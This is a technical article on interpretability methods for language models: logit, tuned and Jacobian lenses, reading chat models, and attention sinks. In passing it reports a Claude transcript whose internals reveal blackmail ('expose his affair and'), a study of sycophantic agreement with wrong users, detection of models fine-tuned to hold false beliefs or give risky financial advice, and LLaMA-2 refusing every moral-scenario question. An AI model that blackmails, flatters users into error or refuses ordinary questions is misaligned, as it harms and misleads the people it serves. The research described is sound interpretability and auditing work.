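5. To read a hidden state, compute $p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$.

If $J_l = I$, step 5 becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$, which is the logit lens. So the logit lens is the special case in which a change at layer $l$ would pass through the remaining layers unaltered.

The top tokens are the words that a vector would, on average across many texts, make the model more likely to output now or later. A word can rank high because the model may output it several tokens from now, since the derivative is averaged over later positions. The derivative is also averaged over texts because, in a single text, it mixes a general tendency to output a word with whatever the model is doing with the concept in that sentence. Averaging keeps the general tendency.

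*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4B, a base model with 34 layers, using the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, the lower layers show possible next words such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears earlier, at layer 21, and is the top token from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The city-to-capital questions in *MicroLens* gave a similar result on the chat version of the same model, with a larger gap between the two lenses.

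#### Cost and checks

The Jacobian lens's matrices take as much space as those of the tuned lens, 10.7 GB for LLaMA-2-70B, but computing them requires one backward pass per hidden-state entry for each text. For a model with 8,192 entries per hidden state, 1,000 texts require about a billion tokens of backward computation, compared with 66 million training tokens for the tuned lens. Far fewer texts may be enough. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two lenses at finding unspoken concepts, and that more texts brought modest gains.

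A laptop is enough for small models. *JLence*, an informal reproduction on open models, reports run times on an Apple M3 Max of about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 13 minutes for 7 billion and 20 minutes for 9 billion. These runs averaged over much less text than the original recipe, so the early layers were noisier.

For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's output because including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readings. The readings changed little when they used medians instead of means, or when they held the attention patterns fixed while taking derivatives.

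The last-layer check cannot catch a wrong Jacobian at an earlier layer, so the code needs other checks. *JLence* includes three good ones. First, setting $J_l = I$ must give exactly the logit lens's scores. Second, $J_L$ must be a multiple of $I$, because a change to one position at the last layer affects only that position, and by the same amount. The final normalisation cancels the multiple, so the last row of the grid still matches the model's output. Third, for other layers, the code can shift the hidden state slightly in both directions, measure the change in the final state and compare it with what the matrix predicts. If the shift is too small, rounding errors distort the result, because the measurement depends on tiny differences between large numbers. On Gemma-2-9B, a shift that suited the smaller models gave an error of 7%, and one ten times larger gave 0.5%.

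### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate step, including multi-step questions, arithmetic, rhyming verse and foreign-language text. For each prompt, the intermediate was a single-token word that appeared neither in the input nor as the predicted output. They applied each lens at one chosen position and checked whether the word was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then combined the results for many values of $k$ into a score that equals 1 when a lens always ranks the intermediate first.

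The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost nothing on word associations and verse. At the position examined in those two sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token shows little else.

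The tuned lens reportedly skips ahead to the answer. In one prompt, the answer is "red" and the intermediate step is Mars. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a protein sequence, the tuned lens gives the next letter, while the Jacobian lens gives a series of related concepts.

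Their explanation is that the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of token is coming and outputs the most likely one. If hidden states of a certain kind usually precede "red", an affine map can learn to output "red" for them, even if the model has not yet worked out the colour. The intermediates sometimes appear lower in the tuned lens's ranking. An early answer under the tuned lens is therefore good evidence that the output is predictable from that layer, but poor evidence that the model has already computed it.

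The order reverses when the goal is to match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worst, with a larger KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength because they want to see the computation rather than an early guess at the result.

They also found that the tuned lens did less than expected in the early layers. Its matrix there is close to the identity, and without its offset $b_l$, its readings are almost the same as the logit lens's. Since the offset is the same for every text, its early predictions are better mainly because the offset reflects how common each token is overall. A readable early row under the tuned lens may therefore contain hardly any information about the text.

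A lens could still match a known intermediate only because their directions happen to coincide, so the researchers also removed or swapped the directions that each lens assigns to a word. This changed the model's output more with the Jacobian lens than with the other two.

These results favour the Jacobian lens for finding unspoken steps, with some reservations. Gurnee and colleagues, who invented the lens, chose the prompts and ran the tests on Anthropic's closed Claude models. They have released the prompts and code, so others can repeat the comparison on open models, but not on the Claude models. The tests also measure what the lens was designed to bring out. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens captures much of the same content in the later layers and is "a very useful tool" in practice.

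Informal evidence from open models mostly agrees. *JLence* used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" between 11th and 61st by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens still ranked it below 50,000th in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did, with "France" close behind. The prompt is a weak test of two-step reasoning, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a simple association could produce the word, but it does show how much later the logit lens picks up the word.

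*JLence* does not match the Claude results on next-token agreement, however. At layer 19, in the middle of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens's top token equalled the model's final choice 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Both percentages are low, and in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens did as well or better. Differences in models and fitting data could explain the mismatch with Claude. The ranking of lenses on one model may not hold for another, particularly a smaller one.

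### A failed replication on GPT-2

The Jacobian lens has done worst on small models. An informal replication compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium by how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, with median ranks of 221 and 220. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the model's top token in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it between 1st and 43rd at every layer.

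The replication's one apparent success came from keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix, which made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the lens's top token was always one of the same nine, all filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries came mostly from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, where the hidden state has very large values whatever the text. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always lists them can score well on rank without using the hidden state. Counting the distinct top tokens across a set of prompts is a quick way to catch this problem with any lens.

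The failure counts against the Jacobian lens less than the scores suggest, mainly because the first test measures next-token prediction. Gurnee and colleagues also found the lens worst at that, and the replication did not test unspoken intermediates. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was little for a correction to improve. The models tested have 124 million and 355 million parameters, far fewer than any for which Gurnee and colleagues make claims.

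Too little data is probably not the main cause. The fit used only 30 texts, later 150, but the larger fit changed almost nothing, and 10 texts were enough on Sonnet 4.5. How the lens is fitted may matter more. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, whereas Gurnee and colleagues saw no real benefit from leaving out early positions. The average derivative in GPT-2 seems to depend heavily on a few odd positions at the start.

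The replication also scored the lenses on the tokens one to five places further on. The Jacobian lens should do well on these because it averages over later positions, but it again did worse than the logit lens, and in GPT-2 medium the gap was larger for more distant tokens. The implementation had passed an identity check and a gradient check, so a simple bug in the derivative is unlikely. However, the replication was informal, had no outside review, and covered only two sizes of one old model. Its results are a good reason to use the logit lens on GPT-2 and to test a newly fitted Jacobian lens against the logit lens on any other model.

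### Which directions the Jacobian lens favours

An average Jacobian may not be meaningful, because each Jacobian describes what the remaining layers do near one hidden state in one text, and an average of many may resemble none of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) checked this on four open language models in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The singular values of the average, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in its main directions, differed clearly from those of the individual matrices.

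They then worked out what survives the averaging. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a hidden state to the final state $\tau$ tokens later. For any direction $v$ of length one, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude, $a(v)$, is the average size of $K_{c,\tau}v$, that is, how much a push along $v$ changes the final states at all. The lag coherence, $\rho_\tau(v)$, is the share of that size left after averaging over later positions. The context coherence, $\rho_c(v)$, is the share of the remainder left after averaging over texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. (Their version counts only later positions, while Gurnee and colleagues also include the current one.)

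A direction that represents the topic of a document has high lag coherence because it pushes the output the same way at every later position. A direction that marks the current word as a noun has low lag coherence because its effects on the next word and the word after that differ and partly cancel. Context coherence is low when other parts of the text change what a direction does. For example, Ostrow and colleagues describe a prompt that announces an "opposite day", after which the model has to process every concept differently.

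The Jacobian lens therefore favours directions with large, steady effects that are similar in every text, regardless of how much of the hidden state they account for. This fits a result from Claude, where the few word directions active at any one position explain at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state. A word's absence from the lens's list is also weak evidence that the model isn't using that information, because the model may be using it in a way that changes from token to token or depends on the prompt.

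To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences driven by three hidden quantities and varied one property at a time. When the quantities differed in how long they persisted, the lens's strongest directions matched them in order of persistence, as predicted. When they differed in lag coherence, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for context coherence were noisier, and some of the strongest directions represented other features of the sequences.

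The product formula needs no experimental support, because each factor's denominator cancels against the factor before it. However, nobody has yet shown that the three factors explain particular readings in a large language model. Ostrow and colleagues propose a variant that weights the later positions by a wave of chosen frequency to pick out fast-changing information such as syntax, but they demonstrated it only in the artificial task.

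### Which projection for which question

| Question | Projection | Preparation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the later layers predict? | Logit lens | None | Gibberish and bias in earlier layers |
| From which layer is the output predictable? | Tuned lens | Training on about 66 million tokens | Naming the answer before the model has computed it |
| Which unspoken words come between question and answer? | Jacobian lens | Backward passes on 10 to 1,000 texts | Missing information whose effect varies with position or context |
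| What happens inside GPT-2? | Logit lens | None | Results that may not carry over to other models |

For a new model, the logit lens is a sensible place to start because it needs no fitting. If its middle rows are unreadable, another projection may help, and it may not need fitting from scratch. Belrose and colleagues published trained lenses for the models in common use in 2023, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts Jacobian lens readings for several open models. Where two projections disagree about a middle layer, both columns are worth showing because they measure different things.

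### Concepts longer than one token

None of the three projections can label a concept that has no single token, because they all end with the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. "Colosseum" is four tokens in Llama-3.1, so it can appear only as a fragment. In one of Claude's transcripts, the Jacobian lens shows the idea of blackmail as "black" and "ext", and a reader who did not already suspect blackmail might well miss it. The projections also don't show how the model connects the tokens they list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight".

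Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. Their template lens covers about 12,700 common words, whatever their length. For each word $w$, Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with it and stop just before it. The average hidden state at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, then gives a direction for the word:

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. On multi-step questions, the template lens found intermediate results of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens did much worse on longer ones. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, and it needs a few hundred forward passes for every word.

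The other extension, the oracle lens, produces whole phrases without a fixed list of words. One model proposes phrases, a second turns them into directions, and training rewards the first for phrases whose directions add up to approximately the hidden state. At the end of an email in the blackmail transcript, one of the lens's phrases was "expose his affair and". The method requires fine-tuning two extra language models. In tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variation in the hidden states, after rescaling to give every direction equal weight.

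## Reading instruction-tuned models

A token projection reads one position at a time, so the user has to choose which one. This is easy with a base model and an unfinished sentence, because the last position predicts the next word and the prompt can be written so that this word is the answer. Choosing the last position often fails with a chat model. The grid looks normal, but the chosen column predicts a greeting, a line break or a marker instead of the answer.

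### One question in three set-ups

Take the question "What is the capital of France?" and a chat model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Without a chat template, the input is "What is the capital of France? The answer is". In the column above the last "is", "Paris" should rank at or near the top in the last layers. This input also works for base models, but chat models are rarely used without a template, so the grid shows them outside their usual format.

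With the full template, the last position before the reply is part of the template. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 it is a line break. LLaMA-2's tags are ordinary text that the tokeniser splits into pieces, so its last position is a closing bracket. The column at this position predicts only how the reply opens. To find the answer, one can run the prompt together with the model's own reply and read the column just before "Paris". If the reply is "The capital of France is Paris", that column is again the one above "is".

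The third option, usually called prefilling, is to keep the chat template but write the start of the model's reply, so that the answer comes at a known position. If the reply starts with "The answer is", the column to read is the one above "is".

In all three cases it helps to look up more than one spelling, because a plot that tracks only one can miss a correct answer. "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are different tokens in most vocabularies. The first is likely after "is", and the second is likely right after a line break.

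A wrong position usually leaves a recognisable symptom:

| What the column shows in the last layers | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| "The", "Sure" or another opener | The position is right for the start of the reply, but the answer comes later |
| Marker tokens, or the word "assistant" | The template code did not open the assistant's turn, or it closed a begun reply |
| A full stop or comma | The position is that of the answer itself, not the one before it |
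| A second question, or more of the user's sentence | The position is in the user's turn, or a bare prompt stops at the question mark |
| The same odd token for every short prompt in a batch | The code padded the prompts on the right and then read the padding |

### First tokens and written answers

A chat model can give the first token of its reply a very high probability even when that token carries almost no information about the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports a test of two versions of Google's Gemma 4, at 31 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The chat version gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth choice about 0.0000003. Yet when forced to start with less likely tokens, it solved nearly as many problems. The base version spread its probability more widely, and its first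 token mattered more. It solved 70% of the problems when it started with its most likely token and 55% when it started with its twentieth choice. A settling layer for the chat model's first column would therefore describe how the model settles on an opening phrase.

Many multiple-choice tests ignore the opener and simply check which option letter has the highest probability at that position. A logit-lens plot that tracks only the letters A to D does the same at every layer, and its last row is identical to the test's result. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this shortcut with the answers that six chat models went on to write. A classifier sorted the written replies into options. These are the results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier:

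| Chat model | Letter and written answer disagree | Accuracy by written answer | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Much of the problem is not visible in the accuracy columns. LLaMA-2 70B loses less than two points of accuracy, but on roughly one question in eight its top-ranked letter differs from the answer it writes. The disagreement rate is therefore the relevant measure for someone studying single prompts.

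Some of the mismatch comes from refusals. LLaMA-2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, although one answer letter always has a higher probability than the others. On 414 survey questions about public issues, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%. The rest comes from openers such as "Sure" and from the wording of the prompt. When the survey prompt included a sample reply, "Answer: C", LLaMA-2 70B's top letter was C about 85% of the time. When the prompt instead included an instruction to start with a single letter, the figure was 32.1%. The written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

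A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also hold up better when the prompt changes slightly. Only one tested model, a Mistral, was about equally robust by both methods, and it was the one whose first token matched its text. All of these models are old, and the larger ones did better, so the exact rates will not carry over to current models. A new model's rate is easy to measure by generating a few dozen replies and counting how many start with the token the plot tracks.

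*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) proposes writing the start of the model's reply as a remedy. This is usually the most convenient choice for layer-by-layer views, but a model that would have refused, or asked what the user meant, now has to continue from the given opening. Users should therefore also generate a reply to the same prompt without the opening. If the two answers differ, the grid describes a reply that the model would not have given on its own.

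### Answers of several tokens

When an answer takes several tokens, most of the useful information is in the column that predicts the first one. Once the first token of "Colosseum" is in the text, the rest are easy to guess, so their columns settle early. Two answers can also start with the same token, and then the first column cannot distinguish them. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by dropping every free-form question whose right and wrong answers began with the same token.

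At the output, it is possible to score the whole word exactly. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, defines the probability that a reply starts with the word $X$ as

$$P_0 = \sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{prompt}) \cdot P(\text{word ends} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

where $v$ runs over the spellings of $X$, with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space. $P(v \mid \text{prompt})$ is the product of the probabilities of the spelling's tokens. The second factor is the probability that the next token does not continue the word, so "Paris" counts and "Parisian" does not. A lens reading at one position has no equivalent, so for intermediate layers Rana falls back on the word's first token.

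### Instructions not to use a word

Rana studied why models so often use a word that the prompt forbids. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana took 2,500 prompts with a natural one-word answer from collections of idioms, Wikidata facts and prompts generated by a language model, and ran each in two versions, one plain and one with an added instruction not to use that word. Both versions used the chat template and required exactly one English word. The first reply token is therefore the answer or its first piece, so the last template position is the right one to read.

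The model broke the rule more often when the forbidden word had a higher probability under the plain prompt ($P_0$). In 16 sampled replies per prompt, the word appeared 5% of the time where $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% of the time where it was at least 0.8. For the layerwise analysis, Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely reply contained the word, which gave 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

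Under the logit lens, the word's probability stays near zero up to layer 21 in every condition. Failures and successes separate in layers 22 to 27. On prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, they look almost the same under the plain prompt, with the probability ending at 0.94 for failures and 0.93 for successes. With the instruction, the probability keeps rising in failures and ends at 0.86, while in successes it peaks around layer 25 and then falls to 0.22.

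They had to separate by the last row of the grid, because that row is the output and the output defines the outcome. How late they separate is informative, but it depends partly on the lens. In the *JLence* tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens picked up "Paris" much earlier than the logit lens did. Near-zero readings before layer 22 are therefore weak evidence that the forbidden word plays no part in those layers.

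Rana also split the output of the last layers into attention and feed-forward parts and computed how much each added to the word's score. On the same strongly expected words, the feed-forward part of layer 27 added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. The attention part subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes, so both parts favoured the word more in failures.

Rana also used activation patching, which copies a value from one run of the model into another. On 250 prompts, Rana took the hidden state at the reading position from the plain run and put it into the run with the instruction, one layer at a time. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, it raised the probability by at most 0.07 at layers 20 to 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The layer 27 result is weak evidence, since copying the final state reproduces the plain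 run's output. The small effects at layers 20 to 25 are more informative. They show that the last two layers can still apply most of the suppression when the state after layer 25 comes from the plain run, because they can attend to the instruction at its own position.

In failures, patching lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15, at layer 24, so the instruction had on average made the word more likely. However, the 250 prompts were balanced across levels of $P_0$, which gives extra weight to failures on weakly expected words, where the instruction most often has this effect. Over the full set, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

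The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. This pattern therefore doesn't explain the failures, though an attention visualisation of the failures alone would have suggested that it did.

In the first version of the paper, Rana left out the chat template, normalised twice at the last layer and padded batches on the wrong side. Rana then corrected the code and reran everything, but the results still cover only one model and one-word answers.

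### How to compare a base model with its tuned version

Chat training doesn't change a model's architecture, so layer 20 of the base model corresponds to layer 20 of the tuned one. A fair comparison also requires the same tokens, the same positions and a defensible choice of projection.

The chat template makes it hard to give the base and tuned models the same tokens. If only the tuned model gets the template, every word of the question can attend to markers that are missing from the base model's text, so the hidden states would differ even if the weights were identical. If both models get it, the base model has to process markers that it may have rarely seen in training. Using plain text for both avoids these problems but takes the tuned model out of its usual format. The best safeguard is to add a third run, so that the tuned model gets the question both with and without the template.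 The difference between its two runs measures the effect of the template alone.

Positions should be matched by token rather than by number, because a template shifts everything after it. To compare the models during a reply, it is best to run the same written reply through both. If each model generates its own, the texts diverge after a few tokens and the columns no longer correspond.

For the projection, let $M_B$ and $M_T$ be the matrices that turn a hidden state into token scores for the base and the tuned model, including any fitted map. Leaving normalisation aside, the difference between the two readings is

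$$M_T h_T - M_B h_B = M_B(h_T - h_B) + (M_T - M_B)h_T$$

The first term comes from the change in the hidden state and the second from the change in the projection. Using $M_B$ for both models removes the second term. But if tuning has shifted a layer's coordinates, $M_B$ fits the tuned model less well, and information that has only moved will seem to be missing. Fitting a separate projection to each model avoids this problem but reintroduces the second term, so a word may appear in only one grid because the two lenses differ. The text used for fitting also matters, particularly if only one lens was fitted on conversations.

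Neither sharing a lens between models nor training one for each is right in general. A tuned lens copied from the base model worked almost as well on Vicuna as one trained for it, which suggests that a base model and its chat version can safely share a lens. A difference between the two models is much more convincing if it appears under both choices than if it appears under only one.

### Late layers and instruction prompts

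Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, avoided having to choose a projection by comparing distances between hidden states instead of tokens. They ran a set of texts through a model and took the last token's hidden state at each layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar states at a given layer, then measured the share of these neighbours that two layers had in common. Rotating all the vectors in a layer doesn't change which texts are neighbours, so the measure doesn't count a rotation as a difference between layers.

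Wolfram and Schein compared neighbours at matching layers of Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version. On web texts, the two models had similar neighbours in every layer. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, they agreed much less in the later layers. Wolfram and Schein show this as heat maps and give no summary number. This is the only base-and-tuned pair whose results they discuss.

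They suggest that later layers may perform the functions that tuning targets, or that the tuning may have trained only those layers. A more ordinary explanation is that late layers hold the model's prediction, and at the end of an instruction a base model predicts more text of the same kind while a tuned model predicts a reply. Either way, the choice of text matters as much as the choice of layer, because a comparison based on news articles would have shown almost no effect of tuning in this model.

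### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Chen and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They took science questions from MMLU that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly on its own but gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong option. Every prompt ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter. They applied the logit lens to the last position at each layer and compared the probabilities of only the four answer letters. All four stayed near 25% up to layer 16. After that, the correct letter became more likely when the prompt left out the user's opinion, while the user's wrong letter became more likely when the prompt included it.

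Patching in the hidden state from the run without the opinion began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. So for about five layers the opinion was already present at the last position and affected the answer, but the logit lens showed nothing. Chen and colleagues traced this effect to a small set of early attention heads, separate from the later heads that retrieve the answer.

They then asked whether chat training had created these heads, and repeated the analysis on the base model. This forced two changes. The base model has no template, so its prompts were plain text. And "I believe" assumes a convention about who "I" is, which comes from chat training, so they stated the opinion as a bare "The answer is (B)". They reran the tuned model with the same wording, but kept its template. The effect of a head is the share of the original preference for the correct letter that patching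 this head alone restores:

| | Early heads (opinion) | Late heads (answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects across heads | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the tuned model's top ten, in the tuned model | 0.116 | 0.118 |
| Average effect of the same heads, in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |

Most of the heads already do the same job in the base model. Chat training left the answer heads almost unchanged and roughly doubled the effect of the opinion heads. Picking the top ten heads from the tuned model favours that model somewhat. But the late heads were picked the same way and show no gap between the two models, so the selection cannot explain much of the doubling.

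The chat template is harder to rule out as a cause. The tuned model received the opinion inside a user's turn, while the base model received it as a line of plain text, so some of the increase could come from the format rather than the weights. Running the tuned model on plain text would separate the two effects.

### Assistant reactions in the user's turn

Tuning also changes what the positions before the reply contain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens in the same way to a production Claude model and the base model it came from. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol and the pain is gone. At the word "is" in that sentence, well before the request, the base model's top tokens are words such as "pain", "now" and "feels", whatever the dose. The post-trained model's top tokens there are "safe",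 "safely" and "maximum" after 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" after 8,000 mg.

They repeated this with nine prompts in which the user mentions a recent death while asking for practical help. For each model, they recorded how high words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked during the user's message and during the reply. Both models wrote sympathetic replies, during which these words ranked at the top. In the post-trained model, these words also tended to rank at or near the top during the user's message, probably because chat training no longer requires the model to predict the user's next word, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply.

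It is therefore worth reading a chat model's layers at the user's words as well as at the last marker. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the prompt sets are small, the researchers chose the reaction words, and outsiders cannot rerun the test on Claude. Anyone who repeats the test on an open pair of models should try both a shared lens and lenses fitted separately to each model.

Writing the start of a model's reply can itself add content to the grid. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes and began its reply with the option it preferred less. The model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. Just after the forced choice, though, the Jacobian lens showed a strong "BUT", far stronger than in the base model or when the reply began with the preferred option.

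The other resembles Rana's experiment. The models had to copy a sentence while not thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The thing appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial, in both the base and post-trained models. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the thing. Gurnee and colleagues cautiously interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they have not shown that the failure produces the words, rather than the instruction not to think about the thing.

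### Projecting the difference between two models

Another approach is to subtract the two hidden states first and project the result. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models that other training runs had pushed in one narrow direction, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. The original models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most were already chat models. For each position $j$ they computed

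$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{tuned}}_{j} - h^{\text{original}}_{j}\right]$$

at the middle layer, averaged over 10,000 ordinary web texts, for the first five positions only. They read this vector in two ways. One was the logit lens. The other was Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words in pairs and records which word the model produces next. Patchscope gave clearer results.

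The readings revealed the subject of the training even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For the baking model, the top tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for art. Across model types, a grading model judged between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant at the best position. The researchers also gave the readings to an AI agent and let it send five prompts to the original and tuned models. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with fifty prompts.

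Ordinary chat training, however, left little or no readable trace in their tests. They think the traces are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on examples about baking can do better in training by always favouring words about baking. In support of this, mixing one part web text with ten parts training data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts the agent no longer reliably found even the general subject. Subtracting LLaMA-2's base model from its chat version should therefore reveal much less than the same comparison would for a model trained on a single subject.

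The logit lens also makes such weak differences look stronger than they are. Its normalisation divides by the vector's length, so a tiny difference produces a list of tokens as definite as a large one does. Reporting the length of $\bar{\delta}_j$ relative to that of a typical hidden state guards against this. So does projecting each model's average hidden state for comparison, as Minder and colleagues did.

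### Long reasoning traces

Many recent chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, so neither end of the text is a good place to look for how the model reaches its answer. At the last template marker, the model is predicting how its reasoning begins. The column just before the final answer often shows the right word in early layers, but by then the reasoning has usually stated the answer, and the model only has to copy it.

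The first mention of the answer in the reasoning is a better place to look, though it may be a guess that the model later drops. Reading the column before every mention of the answer and its main alternatives is safer. One can also cut the reasoning off at several points, add the marker that ends it and the start of a reply, such as "The answer is", and read the last column each time. This shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Because the stop is forced, an early correct answer does not prove that the rest of the reasoning had no effect.

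Sampling also makes runs hard to compare, because two runs of the same prompt produce different reasoning and token 800 in one has no counterpart in the other. Averaging columns by position would blend unrelated moments, so it makes more sense to align the runs by event, such as the first mention of the answer or the end of the reasoning. To compare a base and a tuned model, one can run the same trace through both, though the base model is then processing text it would probably not have written.

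This advice follows from how the projections work, not from experiments on long traces. The amount of data also makes it necessary to choose positions before saving anything. For a model with LLaMA-2-70B's dimensions, 10,000 tokens of reasoning produce a grid of 800,000 cells, and the hidden states alone take up 13 GB.

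## Attention views with thousands of heads

A grid of thumbnails, one per head, works for a small model because a reader can scan it for interesting shapes. Vig noted that this was already difficult with BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that produces 384 patterns for each text. LLaMA-2-70B produces 5,120. On a 4K screen, a grid of 80 rows and 64 columns leaves 60 × 27 pixels for each thumbnail. For a chat of 2,048 tokens, each pattern has 4.2 million cells, so each pixel represents about 2,600 of them. At five seconds per thumbnail, scanning the grid for one text would take seven hours.

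Most of the thumbnails would also look the same, because most heads in a large model put most of their attention weight on the first token.

### What attention sinks look like

If the rows of an attention pattern are the attending tokens and the columns are the tokens they attend to, an attention sink appears as a vertical stripe, usually in the first column. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, reports that the first two layers of Llama-2-7B attend mostly to recent tokens, while the heads in deeper layers concentrate on the first token. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. Full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks. Chat templates often contain line breaks, so a chat prompt may show several stripes.

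Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure a sink by averaging a column. For a text of $T$ tokens, the average weight that position $k$ receives in one head is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{ik}$$

where $A_{ik}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $k$. The sink rate is the share of heads in which $\alpha_1$ exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, it was 92.5% for the base version of LLaMA-2-7B and 92.9% for the chat version. The 13-billion-parameter pair was just as close, so a sink in a chat model is not a product of chat training.

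Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a stricter threshold of 0.8 on the Llama 3.1 family:

| Model | Layers | Total heads | Heads above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

Gu and colleagues found a clear increase with size in only one of five model families. The thresholds may explain part of the difference. At a threshold of 0.3, 99% of the heads in LLaMA-3-8B already qualify, so a larger model could hardly score higher.

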